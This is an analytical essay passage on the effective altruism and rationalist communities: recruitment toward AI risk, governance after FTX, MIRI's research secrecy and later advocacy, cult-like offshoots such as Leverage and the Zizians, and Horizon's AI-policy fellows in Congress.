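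All this evidence was public, which is why Gleiberman calls the agenda "hidden in plain sight". Effective altruism was not clandestine, and it did not conceal its aims as the early Unification Church did when members posed as fellow seekers. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about poverty inspired many members, discussed AI in the last chapter of his 2015 book on the movement. But publication alone did little for the people most likely to be misled, because someone who had only seen a talk about malaria nets had no reason to search old forums.

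### Did people change their minds?

Effective altruists themselves say that their method leads people from poverty to AI. Suppose that $1 million spent on malaria nets saves 200 lives, and that the same sum spent on AI safety lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, the second gift saves 800 lives on average, and vastly more if future generations count. Someone who came to compare charities could reach this conclusion without being deceived. The argument's weak point is the one-in-ten-million estimate, which no trial can measure. If the true figure is ten times smaller, the gift saves 80 present lives on average, and the nets save more unless future people count.

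Many members describe their own change of mind this way. Gleiberman quotes one who took several years to accept the case for existential risk but "never felt duped". In *August 25 EA Newsletter Poll* (2025), a discussion on the movement's forum, Robert Harling recalled nearly drifting into a corporate career. He already sympathised with the ideas, but seeing other people act on them made him feel he had no excuse not to. These accounts come from people who stayed, and former members might describe their experience differently.

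Gleiberman makes the stronger claim that the founders and core leaders put existential risk first from the beginning and regarded work on poverty as merely a step towards it. Some of her evidence on individuals is good. Ord was already working at Bostrom's institute when he came up with Giving What We Can. Nick Beckstead, another early leader, was writing about existential risk in 2010 and 2011 while presenting himself in the press as a campaigner against poverty. MacAskill wrote approvingly in 2012 that new members often moved from poverty or animal suffering to existential risk. But these leaders could have taken existential risk seriously without putting it first, and some of the bluntest quotations come from Yudkowsky, who led a neighbouring community. Gleiberman also chose her quotations to illustrate a pattern and did not count how many leaders held each view.

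The movement's spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that poverty was only a way to recruit people for AI. In 2021 alone, Open Philanthropy gave about $300 million to charities that GiveWell recommended, far more than it needed to keep up appearances. The 2024 survey, which had about 1,850 respondents, also counts against the claim. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that highly engaged members would on average give 38.9% of the movement's resources to causes concerned with the long-term future, 29.6% to people alive now or soon, and 26.1% to animals. If the claim were true, the most committed members would presumably want to spend much less on poverty. However, the survey cannot show what a handful of founders believed in 2012, and respondents' wishes do not decide where the grants go.

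The evidence does support the weaker claim that priorities differ between the centre of the movement and its edges. Ballan reports that engagement was by far the strongest predictor of priorities, with engaged respondents rating AI higher and less engaged ones rating poverty higher. People may come to favour AI as they become more involved, or those who favour poverty may leave. If 20 of 100 newcomers favour AI and 80 favour poverty, and 60 of the poverty supporters leave, AI's share rises from 20% to 50% without anyone changing their mind. Gleiberman thinks many people who resisted the emphasis on AI have drifted away since 2018. To separate persuasion from departure, researchers would need to follow the same newcomers for several years and interview those who left.

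There is good evidence that some influential people stressed poverty partly because it was easier to promote, but much weaker evidence that the founders as a group never cared about poverty for its own sake. Even so, a newcomer deciding whether to give up a career would want to know what the organisers thought was most important.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that effective altruism and neighbouring groups had merged into an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Princeton University's *The Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* lists the four practices they studied: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

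Forum posts, forecasts, papers and prizes can all help to recruit people as well as produce ideas. A student who writes a forum post learns from the votes and replies which arguments other members consider good. Forecasting turns a vague worry into a probability or a date that others can cite. A paper gives its author a credential and its readers a problem they could work on. A prize pays newcomers to learn the field's vocabulary, but the funder sets the question and usually chooses the judges. In September 2022, for example, a foundation connected with the movement offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of the danger from AI.

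Ahmed and colleagues found that members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations and kept contributing to the debate from there. An official might therefore hear the same view from a company researcher, an academic and a think tank, and wrongly assume that each had reached it independently.

Other fields also have forums, prizes and journals, and Ahmed and colleagues did not compare this community closely with any of them. This community is unusual because the same few funders often paid for its student groups, career advice and research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building a separate intellectual world, researchers escaped academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is criticism from reviewers whose friends and funders are outside the community.

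### How separate are safety and ethics?

Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as biased hiring software, and many argue that talk of extinction distracts from people whom AI is already hurting. Safety researchers sometimes reply that calls for justice are too vague for an engineer to build into a system. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two groups work together.

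The study began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword searches and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety, ethics or both. It labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and mapped their co-authorships, leaving out anyone with only one paper. About 83% of collaborations joined two authors from the same camp. Given the sizes of the two camps, the figure would have been about 51% if authors had chosen partners regardless of camp. The links between the camps were also fragile, since 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of them.

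The headline figure overstates the divide between safety and ethics. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had done work that touched on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller's percentages for safety, for ethics and for the whole network are consistent if the calculation either leaves out these mixed authors or assigns each to one camp. People also tend to write with colleagues who study the same topic, so any two specialities would show some separation. A comparison with the gap between, for example, computer vision and speech recognition would show whether this one is unusually wide.

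The boundary also separates research topics, not effective altruists from everyone else. Someone who studies how to make image classifiers robust can count as a safety researcher without any involvement in effective altruism. The study is good evidence that people who worry about different harms from AI rarely write together, but it cannot show whether the cause is loyalty, training, funding or honest disagreement.

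### Who can question effective altruism?

Ordinary participants have little formal power. Giving What We Can has members who sign a pledge, but most people who call themselves effective altruists belong to no formal organisation and have no vote. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the main forum, supports student groups and decides who can attend the largest conferences. Leaders of the movement's organisations also hold invitation-only meetings. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked people at one such meeting about the movement's funding and staffing needs. Twenty-five of them answered, and a shorter version for other organisations received only seven replies.

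Participants often criticise their leaders openly. The researcher Carla Zoe Cremer argued on the forum in 2020 that the movement prized agreement with its values, admired intelligence and deferred to a few leaders. She thought this would make people too alike to notice shared mistakes. In 2021 she and Luke Kemp criticised the study of existential risk for relying on a narrow set of ethical assumptions, and they reported that some colleagues had urged them not to publish in case they lost funding. Many forum users welcomed the criticism. But in Bovens's terms they could only question and judge their leaders, because they could not remove them or redirect grants.

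Open Philanthropy publishes most of its grants, so its influence is much easier to trace than that of Pugwash's anonymous donors. But it answers mainly to the couple whose money it gives away, and an organisation that depends on it has an obvious reason not to offend it.

The purchase of Wytham Abbey shows that outsiders can get answers if they know what to ask. In April 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism bought this manor house near Oxford for £14,854,000 to host events. When Gleiberman asked the Centre that October to confirm the purchase, it asked why she wanted to know and then stopped replying. She eventually got the deeds from the public land registry. In February 2023 Open Philanthropy published its grant of about $22.8 million for the purchase and renovation. The Centre's leaders could defend the purchase as a cheaper way to hold many conferences. But they should have expected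 to be asked about it, because their movement had once told people how many lives the price of a laptop could save.

### FTX and the reforms

The movement faced its most serious test in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's most famous example of someone who had become rich in order to give money away. MacAskill had encouraged him to take that path when Bankman-Fried was a student. MacAskill also advised the FTX Future Fund, which by that September had promised about $160 million in grants, many of them for work on AI and other risks to the long-term future. FTX had secretly used billions of dollars of its customers' money. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

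*Time* magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had complained to several of the movement's leaders years earlier about how he ran his trading firm. Professional investors with far more access to FTX's accounts also missed the fraud. Still, nobody in the movement had a duty to investigate a donor or the power to make others act on what they found. Cremer later wrote that before the collapse she had urged leaders, including MacAskill, to adopt reforms such as protection for whistleblowers.

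Outside bodies then imposed the consequences. Effective Ventures, the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Britain's Charity Commission opened an inquiry into Effective Ventures' British charity. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone at the organisation had known of the fraud, but Effective Ventures published only a summary of the findings.

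Effective Ventures also changed its structure. MacAskill and Beckstead, who had run the Future Fund, left its boards in 2023, and its projects began to separate into independent organisations with their own boards. A small task force published advice on conflicts of interest, whistleblowing and how boards should work. Separate boards should make it clearer who is responsible for a decision, and one scandal is less likely to threaten every project. But the task force could not make anyone follow its advice, and none of these changes gave participants a vote or reduced the movement's dependence on one large donor, which had increased with the loss of FTX's money. The Centre's current strategy includes finding a wider range of funders. Li and colleagues list "bad actors" among the risks of growth.

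A defender can object that donors are entitled to choose what they fund, and that elections would be easy to rig in a movement with no membership list. These are reasonable arguments against letting anyone who turns up decide on grants, but they do not apply to protecting whistleblowers, declaring conflicts of interest or publishing an investigation in full, because none of these requires elections.

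### The costs of relying on an elite

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe work on extreme AI risk as an elite-led project rather than a mass movement. They think its close ties to large donors and technology companies help explain how a niche concern became mainstream. A small network can also move quickly. Yudkowsky, for example, introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became its first backer. But that introduction also helped launch one of the companies racing to build the technology Yudkowsky feared, which shows the danger of the strategy.

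Climate and animal-welfare campaigners presented their causes early on as problems for society, whereas AI safety advocates presented theirs mainly as a technical problem. Campos and Schiff argue that this choice affects the sector's fundraising, its influence on policy and the kind of people it attracts. They compare the sector to the people who worked on nuclear safety or built the open-source internet, and think it has much to learn from more durable social movements. An elite project has few supporters to call on if a friendly minister leaves office or a donor loses interest. Its members may also make the same mistakes, since they tend to have similar educations and read the same authors. Campos and Schiff note that critics have called the sector's culture a "near-monoculture", and that only a minority of the people at two of its founding institutes had a background in technical AI research.

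Involving the public would also have drawbacks. Many of the problems are technical, and a mass campaign might settle on a popular remedy that does not work. But a movement that gets so little feedback on its strategy especially needs criticism from people who do not share its assumptions.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code to make research easier for outsiders to check. Its eight principles include independent verification and a full account of what remains uncertain. A four-level "disclosure ladder" lets researchers limit access to dangerous or commercially sensitive details without keeping everything secret. Researchers following the code would record enough of the evidence behind a safety claim for someone else to examine it, but this would not certify an AI system as safe.

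To test whether the code was needed, Navaie examined ten papers about making AI systems behave as intended. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Navaie classified the papers alone, and because the sample was so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%. A larger study, with a second person classifying the papers, is under way.

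Adopting the code would create a free-rider problem. A laboratory that discloses more than its rivals exposes its own mistakes, while everyone benefits from the more reliable knowledge. Navaie therefore wants conferences, funders and laboratories to apply the same standard. Funders are well placed to insist on it because so many researchers depend on them, but the code covers research claims, so the funders' own decisions would not face the same scrutiny.

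## Rationalist organisations: secret research and closed groups

Some true information does harm when it spreads. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this risk an "information hazard" in a 2011 paper, and the idea became the main justification for secrecy among people who worry about AI. The standard example is instructions for making a deadly virus. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds some less obvious cases. Practical details may be all that a careless person who already has the idea for a harmful organism still needs, and information that is harmless today can become dangerous when technology improves.

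A group that is unsure whether a discovery is dangerous has a reason to wait, because it can publish the discovery later but cannot make it secret again once published. But the same post warns that a closed research culture can slow progress, and that people who see only their own part of a project may lose sight of its purpose. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a secret finding is dangerous or merely wrong.

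On the rationalist forum LessWrong, people also use "infohazard" for an idea that harms whoever thinks about it, as Roko's basilisk supposedly did. The word therefore covers both keeping a recipe for a virus from strangers and telling colleagues that a thought is unsafe to have, which are very different practices.

### MIRI stops publishing

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky then came to think that a machine could be very intelligent without being moral, and by about 2003 the institute was working on how to make such a machine safe.

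In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private. Nate Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that results would stay inside MIRI unless its staff explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about dangerous research, in a field whose members routinely posted their papers online.

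Soares worried mainly that nobody could predict where a basic insight would lead. MIRI wanted to understand how to aim a very capable AI at a chosen goal, a problem known as alignment. Some insights might help only with safety, and Soares compared these to interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster. Others might be more like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but helped researchers invent the systems that can. Publishing an insight like that could help people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Since it might take years to find out where an insight led, Soares favoured long delays before publishing.

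Soares also argued that secrecy helped researchers think. Some of MIRI's staff had noticed that they avoided ideas that might turn out to be unsafe to share. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group, because they could have an idea first and judge its danger later. Secrecy would also save the time they had spent explaining half-formed thoughts to outsiders, who Soares doubted were learning much from the explanations.

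Saving time is a much weaker reason to avoid outside criticism than the fear of helping someone build a dangerous machine, since any research group that finds writing papers tiresome could make the same argument. That fear could also be excessive. MIRI had gone to great lengths to check that logical induction, its method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, was safe to publish, though Soares admitted that machine-learning researchers had no practical use for it.

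Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to judge new recruits, get scientific feedback and raise money from donors who could not see what they were funding.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the secret project its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had sought a new foundation for AI that would be easier to understand and control than today's machine learning. Soares did not know whether the fault lay in the theory, in MIRI's execution or in the difficulty of the problem. MIRI deserves credit for announcing a failure that it could easily have hidden. But outside researchers could not spot mistakes during the work and could learn little from it afterwards.

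Donors had kept funding MIRI in the meantime. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million, more than two-thirds of that year's contributions. Another large funder gave about $900,000, and everyone else gave about $1.1 million. Open Philanthropy may have seen more of the research than the public did, but the public could not tell whether it had examined the work or trusted the people doing it.

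An organisation can keep its research secret and still allow some outside scrutiny. An independent expert could examine the work in confidence and publish a verdict on its quality. The AI company Conjecture took a smaller step when it published its internal secrecy rules, partly "to encourage accountability". Outsiders could then criticise the rules, but they would still depend on an insider to report any breaches.

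### From silence to a bestseller

In 2018 Soares insisted that MIRI was doing research and was not trying to persuade anyone. Five years later MIRI made persuasion its priority. Its leaders had lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, and after the release of ChatGPT they found officials and the public much more willing to listen than expected.

MIRI's communications strategy, published in 2024, aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Well-meaning people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. It replied that many other organisations already did this, and that their staff often agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a watered-down message. MIRI left protests to other groups. It wanted a prominent spokesperson besides Yudkowsky, whose limited time and energy were already holding MIRI back.

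In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. According to MIRI (2025), the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Its endorsers included the economist Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. Some journalists called it a must-read and others dismissed it. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI accepted that it was too early to judge the effect.

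MIRI now fits the definition of open advocacy fairly well, since anyone can learn its aims, its leaders and most of its main funders. However, it left some of its communications work out of its review of 2024 for reasons of "discretion or timing". It still depends heavily on a few rich people. About 350 donors gave just over $1.8 million in its 2025 fundraiser, and MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports that Dustin Moskovitz, effective altruism's largest donor, then gave $10 million.

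MIRI's change of strategy does not refute the argument from information hazards, because MIRI can warn about superintelligence without explaining how to build it. But its earlier secrecy weakens the warning in one respect. MIRI's leaders think alignment is extremely hard partly because so little research has succeeded, including their own. Outsiders cannot examine most of MIRI's attempts, so they cannot tell how far those attempts failed because the problem is hard rather than because of MIRI's own limitations.

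### What secrecy did to the researchers

Jessica Taylor turned down a job at Google to join MIRI in 2015 and left in 2017. Taylor (2021) writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that the secrecy began before MIRI announced it. She and other researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because a colleague might have to reveal that a project was secret. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor also wanted to write a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive. People discouraged her, arguing that honest public discussion of the question would make AI arrive sooner.

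In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic episode and entered a psychiatric hospital. She said that secrecy and psychedelic drugs had both played a part. She had spent more than a year among people who took seriously the idea that a blog post could help to destroy the world, and she asked whether it was surprising that she came to believe her own thoughts could destroy it. In a later post, *Occupational Infohazards*, she wrote that her job had required her to think seriously about whether a future AI might torture astronomical numbers of people.

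Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some of their conversations. For example, he thought she had sometimes taken "we" to mean MIRI when he meant humanity. Her later post drew harsher criticism. In the discussion beneath it, *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, Soares called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", and others complained that she presented guesses about people's motives as facts. Taylor acknowledged one factual error and said that nobody's memory of events from years ago was perfect.

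Taylor had also described several other breakdowns in the same social circle. Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist, replied that most of those affected had been involved with either a group around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, or the Zizians, a breakaway group. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this, and Vassar disputed it. After the two talked, Alexander reported that they agreed there had been a cluster of related cases around 2017, but that Vassar might not have been a central member of the affected circle. Taylor, a friend of Vassar's, did not think he was a main cause of her illness.

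None of this can establish why Taylor became ill. Her description of the rules is easier to believe, because they resemble the policy that MIRI announced a year after she left. Military contractors impose similar rules, and most of their staff presumably stay well. But outside inspectors can usually read a military project's files, and its employees can go home to friends who have nothing to do with it. Taylor socialised mostly with people who shared MIRI's fears, and she felt guilty about writing anything mildly critical of its institutions.

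### Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians

Taylor wrote her account after Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research, described her time there. In August 2025, Brennan examined Leverage and two other groups in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, after interviewing ten people connected with these and similar groups.

Leverage, which Geoff Anders led, tried to develop a complete theory of human psychology. Its researchers drew diagrams of one another's goals and beliefs, and questioned one another in "debugging" sessions that could last six hours. They lived together and mostly socialised and dated within the group, so many depended on Leverage for work, housing, friendship and therapy. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other subconscious signals. At first they called these processes "demons" as a metaphor, but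 many began to believe in the occult, and the organisation eventually broke into factions that fought one another with rituals. Its research groups kept their work secret even from each other, so the healthier groups could not see what was going wrong in the rest. Taylor reports that, according to Curzi, people who left signed an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of Leverage.

Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, an annual festival in the Nevada desert. Its leader, Brent Dill, whom others have accused of rape, taught that people make all their choices for hidden, selfish reasons. He also borrowed ideas from a role-playing game about magicians. If a follower objected to his behaviour, Dill would consult several other followers. If three said he was wrong and a fourth agreed with him, he would send the fourth to talk to the objector.

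The Zizians were a loose group of vegan anarchists and transhumanists who took their name from a blogger called Ziz. They regarded MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on better thinking, as corrupt. Brennan reports that people have linked them to six violent deaths, including those of two associates of the group.

As of August 2025, no court had yet tried or convicted anyone over any of the six deaths. Prosecutors had charged Maximilian Snyder with murdering Curtis Lind, a California landlord. Lind had been the main witness against several other associates accused of attacking him in 2022. Another associate faced a murder charge over the shooting of a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont. Ziz faced gun and trespassing charges but was not charged with killing anyone.

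### Why they went wrong

Brennan's explanation begins with Yudkowsky's *Sequences*, the essays that drew the community together. They implicitly promise an art of thinking that will make readers brilliant and successful and let them join the few people who shape humanity's future. Brennan, a rationalist, says that no such art exists. Some newcomers still arrive hoping that a trustworthy authority will perfect their minds and give them a part in a grand plan, and a small group with a confident leader can seem to offer this.

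Many who joined the troubled groups were mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay rent in the San Francisco area. Transgender people, whose families often cut them off, were especially likely to join. The converts Lofland and Stark studied also had no one outside the group close enough to dissuade them. A person with nowhere else to live also finds it much harder to object or leave.

But vulnerable recruits can do well in an intense group. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. In the mornings he told himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He did learn, and he recovered. He now works as a programmer and gives to charity.

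Most of Brennan's interviewees thought that the groups' beliefs had done more harm than isolation or manipulation. Rationalists admire people who act on the full implications of an idea, even when this means breaking social rules. The Zizians held an unusual version of decision theory, the study of how to choose well, in which one should always escalate when threatened. This policy can deter only people who expect it, because they see nothing to gain by threatening someone who will fight back whatever the consequences. A landlord or police officer who has never heard of the theory will not be deterred, and the escalation then leads only to violence.

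Brennan points out that Snyder seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog, so group pressure cannot easily explain what prosecutors say he did. But many people have read about unusual decision theories without hurting anyone. A belief may have guided the violence, but something else must explain why so few people acted on it.

Beliefs about enormous stakes could also justify a leader's demands. Dill persuaded some followers that he would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If that were true, almost any sacrifice of time or money to help him would be worthwhile.

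The clearest contrast came when Brennan asked people how they had spent their days. People in the troubled groups had talked, often about one another. One person described tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip meant that someone planned to let down their comrades. People from healthier groups said they had learned to drive, found a first programming job or scrambled about thirty eggs in a wok. At Leverage too, the team that developed a cryptocurrency stayed more functional than the teams that worked on psychology. It is easier to test a program than a theory about a colleague's hidden motives, which can survive almost any evidence. The causation could partly run the other way, because people already in conflict have more reason to talk about their relationships.

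Brennan counts CFAR among the healthier organisations because it mostly tested its techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped the ones that did not seem to help. Taylor is more critical, recalling that senior people around CFAR and MIRI "debugged" those below them, and that this became mixed up with disputes over who should stay in the organisation. Brennan also says that CFAR sometimes blurred teaching, management and therapy, so the two accounts differ mainly on how bad things became.

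Brennan was close to the people involved, and interviewed former partners, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. These ties gave Brennan unusual access to a community that often distrusts outsiders, but they may also have affected who agreed to talk and how Brennan judged them. The account of the Zizians is the least reliable because Brennan knew of no former members to interview.

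The article's title also assumes that rationalists produce more of these groups than other people do, which nobody has shown. Brennan estimates that there have been about half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of them apparently harmless. That would be one in ten if rationalists have formed 60 houses, camps and small organisations, or one in a hundred if they have formed 600. A fair comparison would also need the rate among start-ups, meditation centres and other intense groups. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, and that people find their scandals more interesting.

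### Is the wider community a sect?

Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard, has suggested that the rationalists as a whole come close to being a cult. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times*, he compared them to religions that persuade people to neglect present problems for a fantastical future. But concern for the future is a sign of a cult only if that future is a fantasy, and people who fear AI disagree with those who don't about whether it is. A group's demands on its members and its tension with society are easier to examine.

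The rationalist community has some of the features of a sect. Tara Isabella Burton's *Rational Magic*, in The New Atlantis, describes its private jargon, its group houses and its hope of saving humanity. Burton also attended a "Secular Solstice" in New York, where people lit candles and put them out to represent the end of superstition. The ceremony was supposed to finish in total darkness while everyone contemplated death and the non-existence of God.

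Burton also found that rationalists were committed to free debate, even with people whose views they found abhorrent. Taylor criticised MIRI on LessWrong, and Soares answered her there. Before he criticised her later post, he asked whether she objected. The forum's staff used that discussion to test separate votes for a comment's overall quality and for agreement with it, so that readers could reward a good argument they thought was wrong. Still, Taylor said that fear had kept her from writing much in public for years, and friends and employers can punish criticism even when a forum welcomes it.

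Most people can leave the rationalist community easily, because they only have to stop reading. Burton interviewed "postrationalists", who had found the community's outlook too cold and turned to meditation, ritual or tarot. Many of them still talked online with the rationalists they had disagreed with. Leaving Leverage was much harder, and some of its researchers found themselves helpless in the outside world.

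Yudkowsky has kept his distance from the community's group houses and from the organisation that hosts LessWrong, and other people serve as MIRI's chief executive and president. Brennan says that Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and rarely tells his readers to do anything. Some readers still defer to him. When Taylor doubted that human-level AI was near, someone told her that she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at reasoning about reasoning. Taylor added that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this argument.

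The strict churches that Iannaccone studied demanded sacrifices from ordinary members, but the rationalist community asks very little of someone who reads a blog and goes to an occasional meeting. Its close ties to Silicon Valley also reduce its tension with surrounding society. The community is better described as a loose network in which a few small, sect-like groups have formed.

Members disagree about whether those groups were exceptions. The writer Aella, whom Taylor quotes, argued that established rationalist communities had excellent norms, and that trouble came when a strong leader and an isolated subgroup adopted new ones. Taylor replied that most of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. Leverage does not fully fit Aella's description, since former members told Brennan that no single person was to blame and that victims and perpetrators were often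 the same people.

The rest of the community sometimes made the isolation worse. At parties, Leverage's researchers had to defend or apologise for their employer, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with people who might have noticed that something was wrong. Brennan advises anyone with a friend in such a group to keep up normal conversation and not to make the friend defend the group.

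## Influence from inside governments and AI companies

MIRI tried to influence AI development from outside governments and AI companies, but many people who share its fears have taken jobs inside them, where they can advise a senator, draft a rule or test a model before its release. Some reached government through a nonprofit that pays their salaries.

### How a policy fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows who know about AI or biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and Washington think tanks. Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, started the fellowship, and Horizon then became a separate organisation. It has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and planned to add another 35 in 2026.

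Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the steps for the next group of fellows. Horizon chooses them through written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test. From January to March they train part-time in how the government works and how to write a policy memo. In April and May they look for a host. Horizon introduces them to offices and helps them prepare for interviews, but the fellows decide where to apply and the hosts decide whom to take. Horizon then pays the salary, $130,000 a year for a standard fellow, and the host directs the work. Most placements last a year, and fellows can sometimes renew them. More than 90% of former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government.

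Open Philanthropy published the names, backgrounds and host organisations of the first 15 fellows. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Three had worked at institutes that study extreme risks, including Nick Bostrom's in Oxford. Others had worked on bias and fairness in AI.

Most of Horizon's money comes from a few sources. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, counts $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this in one year. Another $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy donors and does not have to name the donor behind each grant.

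Congress has rules about staff paid by outsiders. In 1977 a House commission concluded that outside companies or individuals should not pay for the House's official business. The House made an exception for educational fellowships. Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), a sponsor should be willing to confirm its role in writing, and members should not give a fellow duties that benefit the sponsor, even indirectly. The Senate has a similar rule and also requires a public report of who pays each fellow and how much.

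Congress has enforced these rules poorly. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, compared Senate records with a list of 230 placements that the science society AAAS had arranged between 2008 and 2018. POGO's report, *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, found that only 30% of those fellows had filed both required forms. The House collected no forms. These figures predate Horizon, so they don't show whether Horizon's fellows complied.

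A host office therefore knows that Horizon pays its fellow, but nobody has to tell it who funds Horizon. It could have found Open Philanthropy's name with a quick search, but not the names of donors who gave through the community foundation.

### The Politico investigation

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises an October 2023 Politico report that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington through Horizon. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was working on AI legislation with three other senators, each of whom had a Horizon fellow working on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring AI developers to have a licence, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

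Critics accused the network of steering Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain companies now. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of POGO complained that the AI industry was putting its own staff in Congress to write the laws that would govern it.

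Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and hosts set their own agendas, and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said his organisation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". He said that Horizon's founders had run the first round as consultants to Open Philanthropy. That fits his denial, but outsiders must have found the separation hard to see, since Open Philanthropy's own announcement had called the programme "our Technology Policy Fellowship".

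Levine also denied that licensing would favour OpenAI and Anthropic, arguing that the rules would fall mainly on companies with the resources to build the most powerful systems. Critics thought licences would protect the two companies from competitors. Whether they would depends on how Congress writes the rule. If every developer had to spend $10 million on compliance, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue and a company with $100 million would spend 10%. If the rule applied only to the largest models, the smaller company would pay nothing until it tried to build one.

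The charge of covert influence is weak, because Horizon and Open Philanthropy had named the fellows. If the programme is advocacy at all, it is still partly closed, because the public cannot see what the fellows advise. Other groups in Washington hid more. The founder of the AI Policy Institute, which also worked on catastrophic risks from AI, said that its first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance (Matsakis, 2023, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*).

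### How unusual is Horizon?

Outside groups have paid for congressional fellows for decades. According to AAAS's *Program History*, the society sent its first seven scientists to Congress in 1973, and nearly 4,000 people have since taken part in its fellowships. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists almost a hundred programmes, including those of Horizon, the American Chemical Society, the US Army and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. AI companies pay for fellows more directly than Open Philanthropy did. Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia paid about 35% of the cost of a group of AI experts that AAAS placed in Congress.

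Companies can also gain access to congressional staff through industry-funded trips. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, June 2026) describes how an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Texas to meet executives and lobbyists. The companies they met wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

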